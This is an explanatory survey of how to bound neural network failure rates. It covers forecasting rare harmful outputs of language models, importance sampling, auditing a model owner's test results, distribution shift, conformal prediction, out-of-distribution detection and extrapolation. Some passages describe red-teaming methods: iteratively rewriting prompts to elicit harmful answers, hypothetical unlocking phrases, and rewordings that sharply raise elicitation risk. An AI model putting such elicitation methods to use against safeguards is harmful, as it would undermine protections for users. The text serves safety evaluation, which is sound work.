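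The researchers tested this assumption by comparing forecasts with results on larger sets of queries. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. For each query, the researchers computed the probability that the model under test would respond with a particular harmful sentence. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, so some of the others must have missed by far more. Underestimates, which are the more dangerous kind of error, occurred in 34% of cases, against 72% for the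 simpler method.

One fixed sentence poorly represents all the ways an answer can be harmful, so in a smaller experiment Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those containing a key word. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. Many, but not all, of the tails were roughly straight.

These checks covered sets of queries at most about a thousand times larger than the test, all from the same source as the test. Extending the straight line also assumes that larger sets contain no new kind of failure. If 1 query in 100,000 contains some phrase that unlocks harmful answers, a test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly not include one, and the ten highest scores will not reflect the phrase's effect. Jones and colleagues can forecast a failure they have never seen, but only if the scores of less extreme queries already trend towards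 it.

Measuring small elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to reduce the number needed. They alter the model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, and sample from that version. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

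Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers in a tenth of samples, and gives each one 1,000 times as often as the original model would. Among 500 samples we expect 50 harmful answers. Each counts as a thousandth of an answer, so the estimated rate for the original model is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. The original model would most likely have given no harmful answers in 500 samples. Angell and colleagues report that their estimates match those from plain repeated sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs access to the model's weights, but it still estimates from samples, unlike the mechanistic methods in a later section.

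The same paper shows how much a single answer per query can miss. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small or medium-sized models. When they took only the answer built from the most likely word at each step, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. These results, too, depend on the judge, which was another language model. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to about 63% of the requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge's false alarms were rarer than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

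Angell and colleagues also predict the risk from new queries, but they assume no shape for the tail and use only F, the share of test queries whose risk is at or below some level. If n new queries come from the same source as the test queries, the chance that at least one exceeds the level is 1 − Fⁿ. For example, if 1 test query in 1,000 exceeds it, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries will too. But if no test query exceeds the level, F is 1 and the predicted chance is zero, however many queries follow. So unlike the straight line, this method can't forecast risks higher than any in the test.

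To check the predictions, the researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. They estimated the risk of all 7,725 versions, made the prediction from a random 30% and compared it with the other 70%. The two agreed well. If they split the individual rewordings at random, as their description suggests, nearly every request had versions in both groups, which made this an easier test than predicting the risk of new requests. The rewordings did differ a lot in risk, though. One request to the model Phi-4 had an estimated risk of 5 in a trillion, while its riskiest rewording had 1.5 in 1,000.

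### Searching for failures

Testers can search for the inputs most likely to cause a failure instead of drawing inputs at random. For a network with numerical inputs, they can calculate how the output changes when each input number moves slightly, adjust the numbers a little in the direction that makes the output worse, and repeat. For a language model, a person or another model can repeatedly rewrite a prompt, keeping the changes that bring the response closer to a harmful answer.

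A single failure, however we find it, refutes a universal claim, as the input 10 did for N, the three-unit network meant to square numbers. But we can't infer from one failure how often such failures occur. Jones and colleagues point out that optimisation can find failures too rare to matter in practice. It can also miss common ones, because it gets stuck or searches over the wrong kind of input.

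A search can fail to find a large error even when one exists. Suppose we add a spike of height 100 to N between x = 1 and x = 1.001. We then search between 0 and 3 by repeatedly moving x slightly in the direction that increases the error. From almost any starting point, the search climbs to 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5, where the error is ¼, and stops. The spike doesn't affect the slope elsewhere, so the search finds it only by starting inside it. With random starting points, that happens about once in 3,000 attempts.

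The 3/n bound doesn't apply to the inputs tried in such a search, because they aren't drawn at random. Kaur suggests interpreting a search that finds nothing by comparing how often the same procedure succeeds against unsafe models and against safe ones. If it would find a harmful answer in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, then finding none multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. It would take about 4,400 random tests without a failure to shift the odds as much between a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and half that rate. But if the search succeeds against 90% of both kinds of model, finding nothing leaves the odds unchanged. A search might succeed against a safe model by finding a harmful answer too rare to matter. Kaur's percentages are illustrations, and measuring them for a real search would require running it on models whose faults are already known.

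### Checking a large test with a few evaluations

The company that owns a model can run large tests more easily than an outside auditor can, but it has a reason to make the results look better than they are. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies how an auditor can use the company's work without having to trust the company.

Suppose the owner claims the model fails on 2% of inputs, and the auditor wants to detect a true rate of 3% or more. The auditor needs a sample of around 10,000 inputs to keep chance variation in the sample's failure rate small compared with the gap of one percentage point. In the simplest protocol, the owner evaluates the model on the whole sample and sends the auditor a list showing whether the model failed on each input. The auditor calculates the failure rate from the list and re-evaluates 300 randomly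 chosen entries.

If 3% of the sample really fails, the owner must misreport at least 100 of the 10,000 results to lower the reported failure rate to 2%. Each check then has at least a 1% chance of finding a false entry, so the chance that none of the 300 checks finds one is at most 5%. This is the 3/n rule applied to errors in the owner's list instead of failures of the model.

For a gap of g, the owner runs on the order of 1/g² evaluations and the auditor on the order of 1/g. Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can improve on these orders of magnitude in general. Their protocol needs about as many evaluations as the simple one but much less communication. Instead of sending the full list of failures, the owner first sends only the total number and then justifies that total over several rounds.

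The saving depends on where the inputs come from. If they are real data, such as conversations with users, the auditor still has to collect about 1/g² of them, and Couteau and colleagues prove that no amount of interaction avoids this. If a public program generates the inputs, the auditor only has to generate the ones it checks. Everyone can derive the sample from a random number that nobody controls, such as a lottery result. The owner then evaluates the model once, and any number of auditors can check the results. However, the certificate then covers only generated inputs, which may differ from real ones.

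The auditor and the owner may also honestly disagree about what counts as a failure. Couteau and colleagues have a protocol that handles this as long as the gap g is more than twice the average disagreement κ. The effective gap is then g − 2κ. If they disagree on 0.3% of inputs, a gap of 1% shrinks to 0.4%, and the auditor's work grows about sixfold.

All these protocols assume that the owner fixes the model before learning which inputs are in the sample. Otherwise the owner could adjust the model to do well on those inputs.

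The owner's help saves the auditor no evaluations when failures are very rare. An owner who claims that nothing fails can send a list that shows no failures, and the auditor then has to search for one alone. Ruling out a failure rate of g with 95% confidence still takes about 3/g evaluations, or about three billion for a rate of one in a billion.

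## Statistical guarantees when the source of inputs changes

The 3/n bound on a network's failure rate holds only for inputs from the source that produced the tests. If a new source produces inputs that the old one never could, the tests put no limit on how often the network fails on those inputs.

Suppose the old source produces only the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3. The three-unit network N passes every test on them whether its task is to square numbers or to calculate water bills. If the new source always produces 10, N is always wrong if the task is squaring and always right if it is calculating water bills. The test results are identical in both cases, so we can't use them to tell which case we are in. Zhao similarly argues that if two tasks look alike under the old source but need different outputs under the new one, no training method that uses only old data can guarantee a low error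 on both.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, extend this argument to every learning algorithm. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. An algorithm has seen whether six of the kinds are tasty and has to predict whether the other two are.

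There are four ways to label the two unseen kinds. Whatever the algorithm predicts, both predictions are right under one labelling, exactly one is right under two labellings, and neither is right under the last. The average error over the four is therefore ½, the same as for tossing a coin, even for an algorithm that always predicts the opposite of what one would infer from the data.

The average gives every labelling equal weight, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If all labellings are equally likely, the cases we have seen carry no information about the others. They conclude only that no algorithm can succeed everywhere on data alone, so each needs an assumption that connects the cases it has seen to those it hasn't. I think this weaker conclusion is right, and a guarantee about a new source needs such an assumption too.

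### Limiting how much more common an input becomes

One such assumption is that no input becomes more than w times as common as before. Let p(x) be the probability of an input x under the old source and q(x) its probability under the new one. The assumption is then that the density ratio, q(x)/p(x), is at most w for every input. The new failure rate is the sum of q(x) over the inputs where the network fails, and the old failure rate is the same sum with p(x) in place of q(x). The new rate is therefore at most w times the old one.

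For example, if 10,000 clean tests give a limit of 0.03% for the old source and w = 50, the limit for the new source is 1.5%.

The failure rate can grow by the full factor. If x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 3, N's output differs from the square of x by more than 0.24 on a fifth of inputs. If a new source produces only those inputs, each five times as often as before, the failure rate rises from 1/5 to 1.

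The bound also requires the right answer for each input to stay the same, and it requires knowing w, which can't be determined from the old tests. Running 200 tests without a failure on inputs from the new source would give the same limit of 1.5% without any assumption about w. The bound is therefore most useful when inputs from the new source are hard to collect or label.

A change that hardly matters can also make w very large. Suppose a new camera has a dead pixel that is always black, and the same pixel was black in 1 of every 1,000 old images. Then w is at least 1,000, so 10,000 clean tests can't give a limit below 30%, even if the pixel doesn't affect any label.

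### Differences that matter to a classifier

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, count only the differences between sources that affect a chosen set H of classifiers, each of which gives one of two answers. For every classifier h in H, their bound is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ,

where ε_S(h) is the error rate of h under the old source S and ε_T(h) is its error rate under the new source T.

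The second term, ½ d(S, T), is the largest change from S to T in how often a pair of classifiers in H disagrees. If one pair disagrees on 4% of old inputs and 10% of new ones, and no other pair's rate changes by more, the term is 6%. The last term, λ, is the smallest value of ε_S + ε_T that any single classifier in H achieves.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. Whenever h is wrong on a new input, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on new inputs. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½ d(S, T) higher on new inputs than on old ones. On old inputs, h and h* disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

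The dead pixel has little effect on d if no classifier in H depends much on a single pixel. But if H contains every network of a given size, some of those networks depend on that pixel alone, so ½ d(S, T) is close to 1 and the bound, though true, is too large to be useful.

We can estimate d without knowing any right answers by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The better it separates them, the larger d is. Because the estimate comes from a finite sample, the theorem adds an allowance to its bound on the error rate. The allowance grows with the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that classifiers in H can label in every possible combination. With 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each source and a VC dimension of 10, far lower than a large network's, the allowance at 95% confidence is 0.57, which is large because an error rate can't exceed 1.

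Estimating λ requires labels for the new inputs, because λ includes an error rate on them. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that learns from some users' mail and then serves a new user. Suppose two people receive the same mix of mail, and 30% of it is newsletters, which the first person wants and the second considers spam. A filter that is perfect for the first person is wrong on 30% of the second person's mail. The old error, on the first person's mail, is zero, and d is zero because the mail is the same. The whole 30% is in λ, since any filter gets each newsletter wrong for one person or the other. If the second person also wanted the newsletters, λ would be zero, but the unlabelled mail would look the same.

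Some newer algorithms can decline to return a classifier. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) defines a learner that receives labelled old examples and unlabelled new ones, and either detects a shift and rejects the new examples or returns a classifier with a guaranteed bound on its error. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives efficient algorithms of this kind for neural networks. The bound still includes λ, so such a learner can still fail on the newsletters. It would not reject the mail, because there is no shift in it to detect.

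### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces each output of a network with a range that contains the right answer with a chosen probability.

Suppose a network predicts delivery times, and we want ranges that contain the true time with probability at least 80%. We take nine deliveries that the network didn't see in training and record the size of each error. From smallest to largest, the errors are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 12 and 20 minutes. The error on a tenth delivery is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, so with probability 80% it is among the eight smallest. In that case it is no larger than the eighth of our nine errors, which is 12 minutes. If the network predicts 30 minutes, the range is 18 to 42 minutes. In general, with n recorded errors and a target probability of 1 − α, we take the error whose rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

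This argument requires the ten deliveries to be exchangeable, meaning that every order they could have occurred in is equally likely. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable. The argument doesn't require the network to be accurate, because an inaccurate network gets wide ranges.

The 80% is an average over all deliveries. Suppose a third of deliveries happen in rain, and the predicted ranges contain the true time for every dry delivery but only 40% of rainy ones. The ranges still meet the 80% target. If the share of rainy deliveries then doubles to two-thirds, the average drops to 60%.

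When we know how the source has changed, we can correct for it. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) does this by weighting each recorded error by its density ratio. Suppose the errors of 5, 12 and 20 minutes came from rainy deliveries. Rain becomes twice as common, so those three errors get a weight of 2 each. Dry weather becomes half as common, so the other six get ½ each. The nine weights add up to 9, and if the new delivery is rainy, its own weight of 2 brings the total to 11. We then add up the weights, starting from the smallest error, until they reach 80% of 11, which is 8.8. The errors up to 12 minutes have a total weight of only 7, so we go on to 20, and the range becomes 10 to 50 minutes.

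If we wanted 90% instead, the accumulated weight would have to reach 9.9. The weights of the nine errors total less than that, so the range becomes infinite. The range is also infinite for a delivery in snow, at any probability below 100%, if the old source never produced snow. This is correct, since the recorded errors contain no information about snow.

The correction assumes covariate shift, which *JAWS* (2022) defines as a change in how common the inputs are while the distribution of the right answer for a given input stays the same. If the company replaces its vans with bicycles and the network's inputs don't record this, the weights can't correct for the change. The correction also requires knowing the density ratios or estimating them well. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends weighting to cases where, over several rounds, the new source depends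 on the earlier data.

### Assuming a stable mechanism

The distribution of the right answer for a given input often changes, especially when the thing we want to predict causes the input. Suppose a blood test is positive for 90% of people who have a disease and 10% of people who don't. If 10% of people have the disease, half of those who test positive are ill. If 50% have it, 90% of those who test positive are ill. The probability of illness given a positive test has changed, so this isn't covariate shift.

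But the disease affects the test in the same way as before. If we know this, we can find out how common the disease has become without diagnosing anyone. When 10% of people are ill, 18% of tests are positive, and when half are ill, 50% are, so a clinic that sees 50% positive tests can infer that half its patients are ill. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) bases prediction ranges on a similar assumption, that the distribution of a measurement, given the outcome and its context, stays the same even if the outcome and context change in frequency. The paper also examines whether the unlabelled inputs determine the correction. In the clinic example they do, but they wouldn't if the test were positive equally often for ill and healthy people.

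A network can instead predict an outcome from its causes. *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* (2019) shows that a model that uses only the direct causes of an outcome stays valid when someone intervenes on any of the inputs, provided the data include all those causes. For example, if a clinic hands out cough medicine, coughing becomes a worse sign of lung disease, but smoking still predicts the disease as well as before.

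So knowing that a mechanism is stable helps establish which relationships will survive the change, which no sample from the old source can show. People can look for such relationships by comparing several sources. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) traces this idea to a 2016 paper by Jonas Peters and colleagues, which describes a method for finding inputs that have the same relationship to the outcome in every available source. Under certain conditions, these inputs are the direct causes of the outcome. However, a relationship that held in five hospitals may not hold in a sixth.

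Even if a mechanism stays the same, observations from one range of inputs don't determine how it behaves outside that range. For example, a water company may charge every customer by the same tariff, but you can't work out the price of the tenth unit from bills for up to 3 units. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) proves that in nonlinear models, generalizing to inputs outside the observed range requires strong further assumptions.

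### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system could also detect inputs that didn't come from the old source and pass them to a person. To guarantee that this works, we would need to prove limits on both the share of inputs from the old source that the detector flags and the share from new sources that it misses. The second limit is harder to prove because it has to hold for every new source that might turn up, and the developer has examples only from the old one.

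*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies when this is possible. It calls detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples, gets as close as we like to the lowest achievable error, at a rate that holds for every pair of sources under consideration. The paper proves that detection isn't learnable in general. When both sources can produce the same input, we can't tell from the input which one it came from. Detection isn't always learnable even when the sources never overlap. In that case, detection with fully connected ReLU networks, where each unit receives every output of the previous layer, is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

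A finite number of possible inputs helps because a detector can accept only the inputs it has already seen. If the familiar and unfamiliar sources don't overlap, this detector never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarm rate falls towards zero as it sees more familiar inputs. This helps little in practice for digital images, because there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades of grey.

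Unfamiliar inputs are easier to detect if they are always some minimum distance from familiar ones. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers between 0 and 3, and unfamiliar ones are always more than 0.1 away from all of them. A detector can then safely accept any input within 0.1 of an example it has seen and flag the rest. If we divide the interval into 30 cells of width 0.1, a false alarm can occur only when a familiar input lands in a cell with no examples. After n examples, the average probability of this is at most 30/(2.718n), so about 1,100 examples keep false alarms to 1%. For inputs made up of ten such numbers, the same argument requires more than 10²¹ examples. Real data usually occupy only a tiny part of the possible space, which can make the task much easier, but the guarantee then also depends on this being true of the data.

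*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) examines which assumptions of this type are enough for a detector to be learnable. A minimum distance between the sources is enough, and if the familiar inputs also lie within a region of known size, we can say in advance how many examples the detector needs. Knowing only that the sources don't overlap isn't enough, even with no limit on how many examples the algorithm can use. This disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Garov and Chaudhuri think it plausible that practical detectors do well on benchmarks because benchmark data have helpful properties.

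Most practical detectors reuse a classifier trained for another purpose. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this can't work reliably, because a classifier learns only what separates its own classes. They trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A detector that measured how far each input's internal features were from those of the training pictures had an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as less familiar than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped.

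Larger networks had the same problem. Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and trained a linear classifier to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones by their features. The classifier couldn't clearly separate the two on the harder sets, even though it had been given examples of the unfamiliar images, which a real detector wouldn't have. A nonlinear classifier might have done better. Restricting a distance-based detector to the most useful features raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the features that helped with one set of unfamiliar images made the detector worse on others.

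Other detectors flag inputs on which the classifier is unsure. But a classifier can be unsure about an ambiguous picture of a familiar kind, and a cat-or-dog classifier can be confident about an airplane. With some architectures, confidence even rises far from the training data. Li and colleagues also examined larger models, ensembles and training on sample outliers, and found that none of these removes the mismatch between uncertainty and unfamiliarity. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend the earlier theorems to AUROC and conclude that we shouldn't expect any detector to work universally.

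### Does accuracy carry over in practice?

Without a guarantee, people often rely on a pattern called accuracy on the line. Networks with higher accuracy on the old source usually have higher accuracy on the new one too, and when researchers plot the two accuracies for many networks, the points lie close to a straight line.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested this pattern with up to 4,200 models per dataset in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025). For chest X-rays, they trained 1,800 models on images from four collections and tested them on a fifth. Across the 71,433 new images, the correlation between accuracy on the old collections and accuracy on the new one was 0.86, on a scale from −1 (a perfect falling line) to 1 (a perfect rising line). They then used an algorithm to search for a subset of the new images with the lowest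 possible correlation, and found one of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, where it was −0.60. Models that did better on the old collections tended to do worse on this subset, but accuracy on the remaining 23% varied enough between models to hide this in the overall correlation.

An algorithm that searches for a low correlation might find only noise, so the researchers chose the images with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a weak one, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the effect. In a set of wildlife photographs, the correlation was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000. That subset included infrared pictures and partly hidden animals, while the images left out included bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. The size of such subsets varies a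 lot. In PACS, a set of photographs, paintings and drawings, the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower contained only 250 of the 3,929 images.

One explanation is that networks rely on spurious correlations, patterns that help under the old source but have no stable connection to the right answer. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* audits the leading datasets and finds that most still show accuracy on the line. It attributes this to test data that rarely include the changes that would make those patterns harmful. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) deliberately changes how labels are distributed across the places the data came from. After this change, accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy under the old source did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy under the new one.

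Some measures may predict a classifier's accuracy on a new source better than its ordinary test accuracy does. *STAMP* (2026) introduces a score that requires no data from the new source. The score ranks 27 ImageNet classifiers in nearly the order of their accuracy on five changed test sets, with rank correlations of at least 0.905. When the part explained by ordinary ImageNet accuracy is removed, the correlations range from 0.662 to 0.949 and are lower for more severe changes.

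These results help people choose between networks, but they don't give a failure rate. Baek, Jiang and colleagues, in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, point out that we can't use accuracy on the line to estimate a network's accuracy under the new source without labelled examples from that source. The ranking would be the same whether every network lost 5 percentage points or 40.

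## What the architecture fixes far from the training data

A network returns an output even for inputs far from its training data. Part of its behaviour on those inputs follows from its architecture, meaning the arrangement of its units and the fixed functions they apply. We can prove facts about this part without running the network.

### Every ray ends in a straight line

A ReLU network has finitely many combinations of on and off units, and within each one its output is an affine function of the input. An input produces a given combination when certain affine functions are positive at that input and certain others aren't. Each of these conditions restricts inputs to one side of a flat boundary, so the inputs that meet all of them form a convex region, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it.

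Suppose we move from the origin in a fixed direction v, so that the input at distance t is tv. This ray can't leave a convex region and later return to it. There are only finitely many regions, so the ray eventually enters one it never leaves, and from there on the output is a straight line in t. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses this fact for networks of any depth, including the convolutional networks common in image recognition. The line can vary with the direction. For example, N, the three-unit network that joins points on the parabola, outputs 5x − 6 far to the right and zero far to the left.

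The argument doesn't show how far out the last region begins. If we add a unit to N that switches on at x = 1,000,000, the output stays the same up to that point and has a different slope after it. Gradient descent on examples between 0 and 3 would never adjust that unit, because it is off for all of them.

### What training adds

A theorem in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* does address distance, but only for networks trained in the neural tangent kernel regime, where the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights of a certain scale and learns in infinitely small steps. The networks have one layer of ReLU units between input and output (two-layer networks, counting layers of weights) and are trained by gradient descent on the squared loss. Training them this way gives the same result as kernel regression, which predicts the output for a new input from its similarity to each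 training example, using a fixed formula for similarity. With that formula, we can calculate what the trained network does far from the training data.

Along any direction v, the slope of the network's output between the inputs tv and (t + h)v approaches a constant as t grows. The possible error in treating the slope as that constant is of order 1/t, so going ten times as far shrinks it by a factor of ten.

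The finite-pieces argument gives no such rate, but it holds for every finite ReLU network, trained or not. Neither result follows from the other, because an infinitely wide network can have infinitely many pieces, and no real network is infinitely wide. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product*, extend straight-line extrapolation to trained networks with more layers. They also prove that networks which multiply the outputs of units together can extrapolate as polynomials instead.

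Experiments suggest that the outputs of real networks become nearly linear soon after inputs leave the training range. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* reports that, across networks with various depths, widths and training settings, a straight line fitted to the outputs outside that range always explained more than 99% of the variation.

If the task is linear, a straight line is the right continuation. The same paper proves that a two-layer network in this regime converges to a linear target everywhere as the number of examples grows. The proof assumes that the training distribution covers a connected region that every ray from the origin meets. In experiments, errors were much larger when some coordinates of the training inputs were always positive, or when one coordinate never changed.

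### Other units, other continuations

Training data can't show which continuation is right. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares the sine function with a polynomial that imitates it,

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880.

The ninth-degree Taylor polynomial of sin x around 0 differs from sin x by less than 0.007 between −π and π. At x = 10, the polynomial is about 1,448, while the sine is −0.54. For any finite training range, infinitely many functions nearly match the sine inside the range but differ greatly from it outside.

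How a network behaves far from its training data depends partly on the functions that its units apply. In *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) prove that networks with units that apply tanh, a smooth function that levels off at −1 and 1, approach a constant along every ray. They add that their separate proof for ReLU also works for smooth functions that approach ReLU far from zero, such as Swish.

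Rocha and colleagues trained a network of 64 units on x² between −3 and 3 using GELU, a similar function that is common in language models. Outside that range the output kept rising on both sides, with slopes of 5.50 to the right and −5.93 to the left. A single GELU unit approaches a sloping line on one side and zero on the other, but this network had some units with positive input weights and others with negative ones, and each group produced one of the two slopes. At x = 200 the network returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000. Of 15 GELU networks of different widths, 14 rose on both sides. The other had only positive input weights and levelled off on the left, which still fits the theorem because a constant is a straight line with slope zero.

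Ziyin and colleagues also tried units that apply x + sin²(x). After training on part of a sine wave, a network of these units continued the wave at the right frequency but with a slightly wrong amplitude. The designers had to guess that the pattern might repeat, but the network learned the pattern itself from the data.

Many networks also contain layer normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs to a fixed average and spread. In a plain chain of layers, this keeps the final output bounded, because the normalized values have a limited size and the later layers have fixed weights. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) use the training data to derive a bound that holds for every input to an infinitely wide network trained to convergence. The bound applies to the output averaged over random starting weights. A low training loss alone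 doesn't guarantee such a bound, because weights with the lowest possible loss can still be chosen to make the outputs arbitrarily large.

A bounded output can still be wrong. In one experiment, the training points lay on a straight line. The plain ReLU network correctly continued the line, while the normalized networks levelled off.

### Near-certainty far from the data

A classifier computes a score for each class and turns the scores into confidences that add up to 1. The usual method is softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. With two classes, the confidences depend only on the gap g between the scores, and the confidence in the class with the higher score is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ).

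Once a ray has entered its last region, both scores are linear in t, so the gap between them is too. Suppose the gap is 0.5t. The confidence is then 0.73 at t = 2, 0.993 at t = 10 and 0.99995 at t = 20. These values would be the same even if all the training data lay within t = 2.

The theorem of Hein and colleagues covers any number of classes. Along almost every ray, the confidence in some class approaches 1, provided there is no region where two classes' scores have exactly the same slope in every coordinate. Training would rarely break this condition by chance. Dividing all the scores by a constant is a common way to reduce overconfidence, but the confidence still approaches 1 further out. If we divide by 10, the gap in the example becomes 0.05t, and the confidence reaches 0.99995 at t = 200.

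The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so no image can be arbitrarily far from the training data. Networks can still be overconfident about unfamiliar images, but showing that takes experiments.

Radial basis function networks behave in the opposite way. Each score is a weighted sum of terms e^(−γd²), where d is the distance from the input to one training example. Far from every example, all the scores are close to zero, so the confidences are nearly equal. Suppose there are two classes, γ is 1 and the differences between the two classes' weights add up to 10. Hein and colleagues' second theorem then guarantees that the confidence is within 0.01 of ½ for every input at least 2.5 away from all the training examples, which is an unbounded region.

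ReLU networks can get a similar guarantee by adding a probability density over their internal features. *PRESCRIBE* (2025) restates a theorem that applies to such networks under a condition on the weights. As an input moves outwards along almost any ray, its features go to infinity, where the density falls towards zero, and the network's measure of its evidence falls with it. Neither guarantee covers unfamiliar inputs that lie close to familiar ones, such as pictures of dogs whose features overlap with those of cats.

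### Certificates far from the data

A classifier is locally robust at an input if its answer stays the same for every input within a set distance of it. A verifier can sometimes prove this, and the proof is a certificate for that input.

Suppose the input in the two-class example is a single number x, and the gap is 0.5x for every positive x. The answer at x = 20 is then the same for all inputs less than 20 away, and the answer at x = 200 is the same for all inputs less than 200 away. In *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, Franco, Lorenz and colleagues prove more generally that, under Hein and colleagues' condition, the answer at a point far enough along almost any ray is locally robust, as long as all the inputs within the set distance lie in the same last region. When they scaled one input up by factors of up to 10,000, the certified distance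 grew in proportion.

Such a certificate is true, but it isn't evidence that the answer is right. The answer is stable only because the scores are far apart, and they are far apart because they change at different constant rates over a long distance.

Franco and colleagues found that, for familiar images, requiring a modest certified distance excluded about 75% of the misclassified ones and only about 11% of the correctly classified ones. They then tested whether certified distance separates familiar from unfamiliar images, using a network they had trained to recognise traffic signs and to have low confidence on a set of unrelated pictures. The AUROC was 0.189, 0.201 and 0.342 on three sets of unfamiliar images, where guessing would give 0.5, so unfamiliar images tended to have larger certified distances than traffic signs. Ordinary detectors scored above 0.97 on the same network.

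This reversal didn't occur for every network. Traffic-sign networks trained in other ways scored between 0.55 and 0.72, and networks for handwritten digits scored between 0.78 and 0.94. So whether a certificate suggests that an image is familiar depends on the network and the images, and we can't tell from the certificate alone which case we are in.

### The exactness criterion

Rocha and colleagues argue that a model generalizes outside its training distribution only if it computes a structure equivalent to the process that generated the data. They call the two equivalent when the model's parts and operations correspond to those of the process in a way that preserves the process's relations on every allowed input. A program that multiplies x by itself meets this criterion for squaring, but a chain of straight segments fitted to the parabola doesn't, however small its errors. The criterion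 applies only to the computation that produces the model's answers, so the model can use approximations during training.

The training data must also determine the right structure. A ReLU network can exactly represent a sawtooth wave with 50 teeth, but if the training data cover only three of them, the data don't determine the other 47.

Rocha and colleagues present the criterion as an account of observed successes and failures, not as a theorem. They also describe results that would refute it, such as a fitted approximation to a process that isn't piecewise linear staying exactly right even when an adversary chooses the new inputs.

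The main experiment uses the function sin(x² + y²). The training set was 1,200 points from a quarter of a ring, at distances between 1 and 2.2 from the centre, and the test points were at distances from 2.2 to 4. A ReLU network had an error of 2.33 on the distant points. Networks with sine units fitted the training points 6 to more than 100 times better, but their error on the distant points was between 1.10 and 1.31. The true values lie between −1 and 1, so a model that always output 0 would never be off by more than 1.

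A computer search through formulas built from a fixed list of operations found the exact formula, sin(x² + y²). When the researchers removed sine from the list, the best formula had a clearly visible error on the training data, so they could detect the failure without testing points far from that data.

The formula repeats whenever u = x² + y² grows by 2π. For example, a point at distance 3 from the centre has u = 9, and sin(9) equals sin(2.717). Points about 1.65 from the centre have u = 2.717, and the training data cover them. Knowing the period, we can trace 56.3% of the distant test points back to the training range this way.

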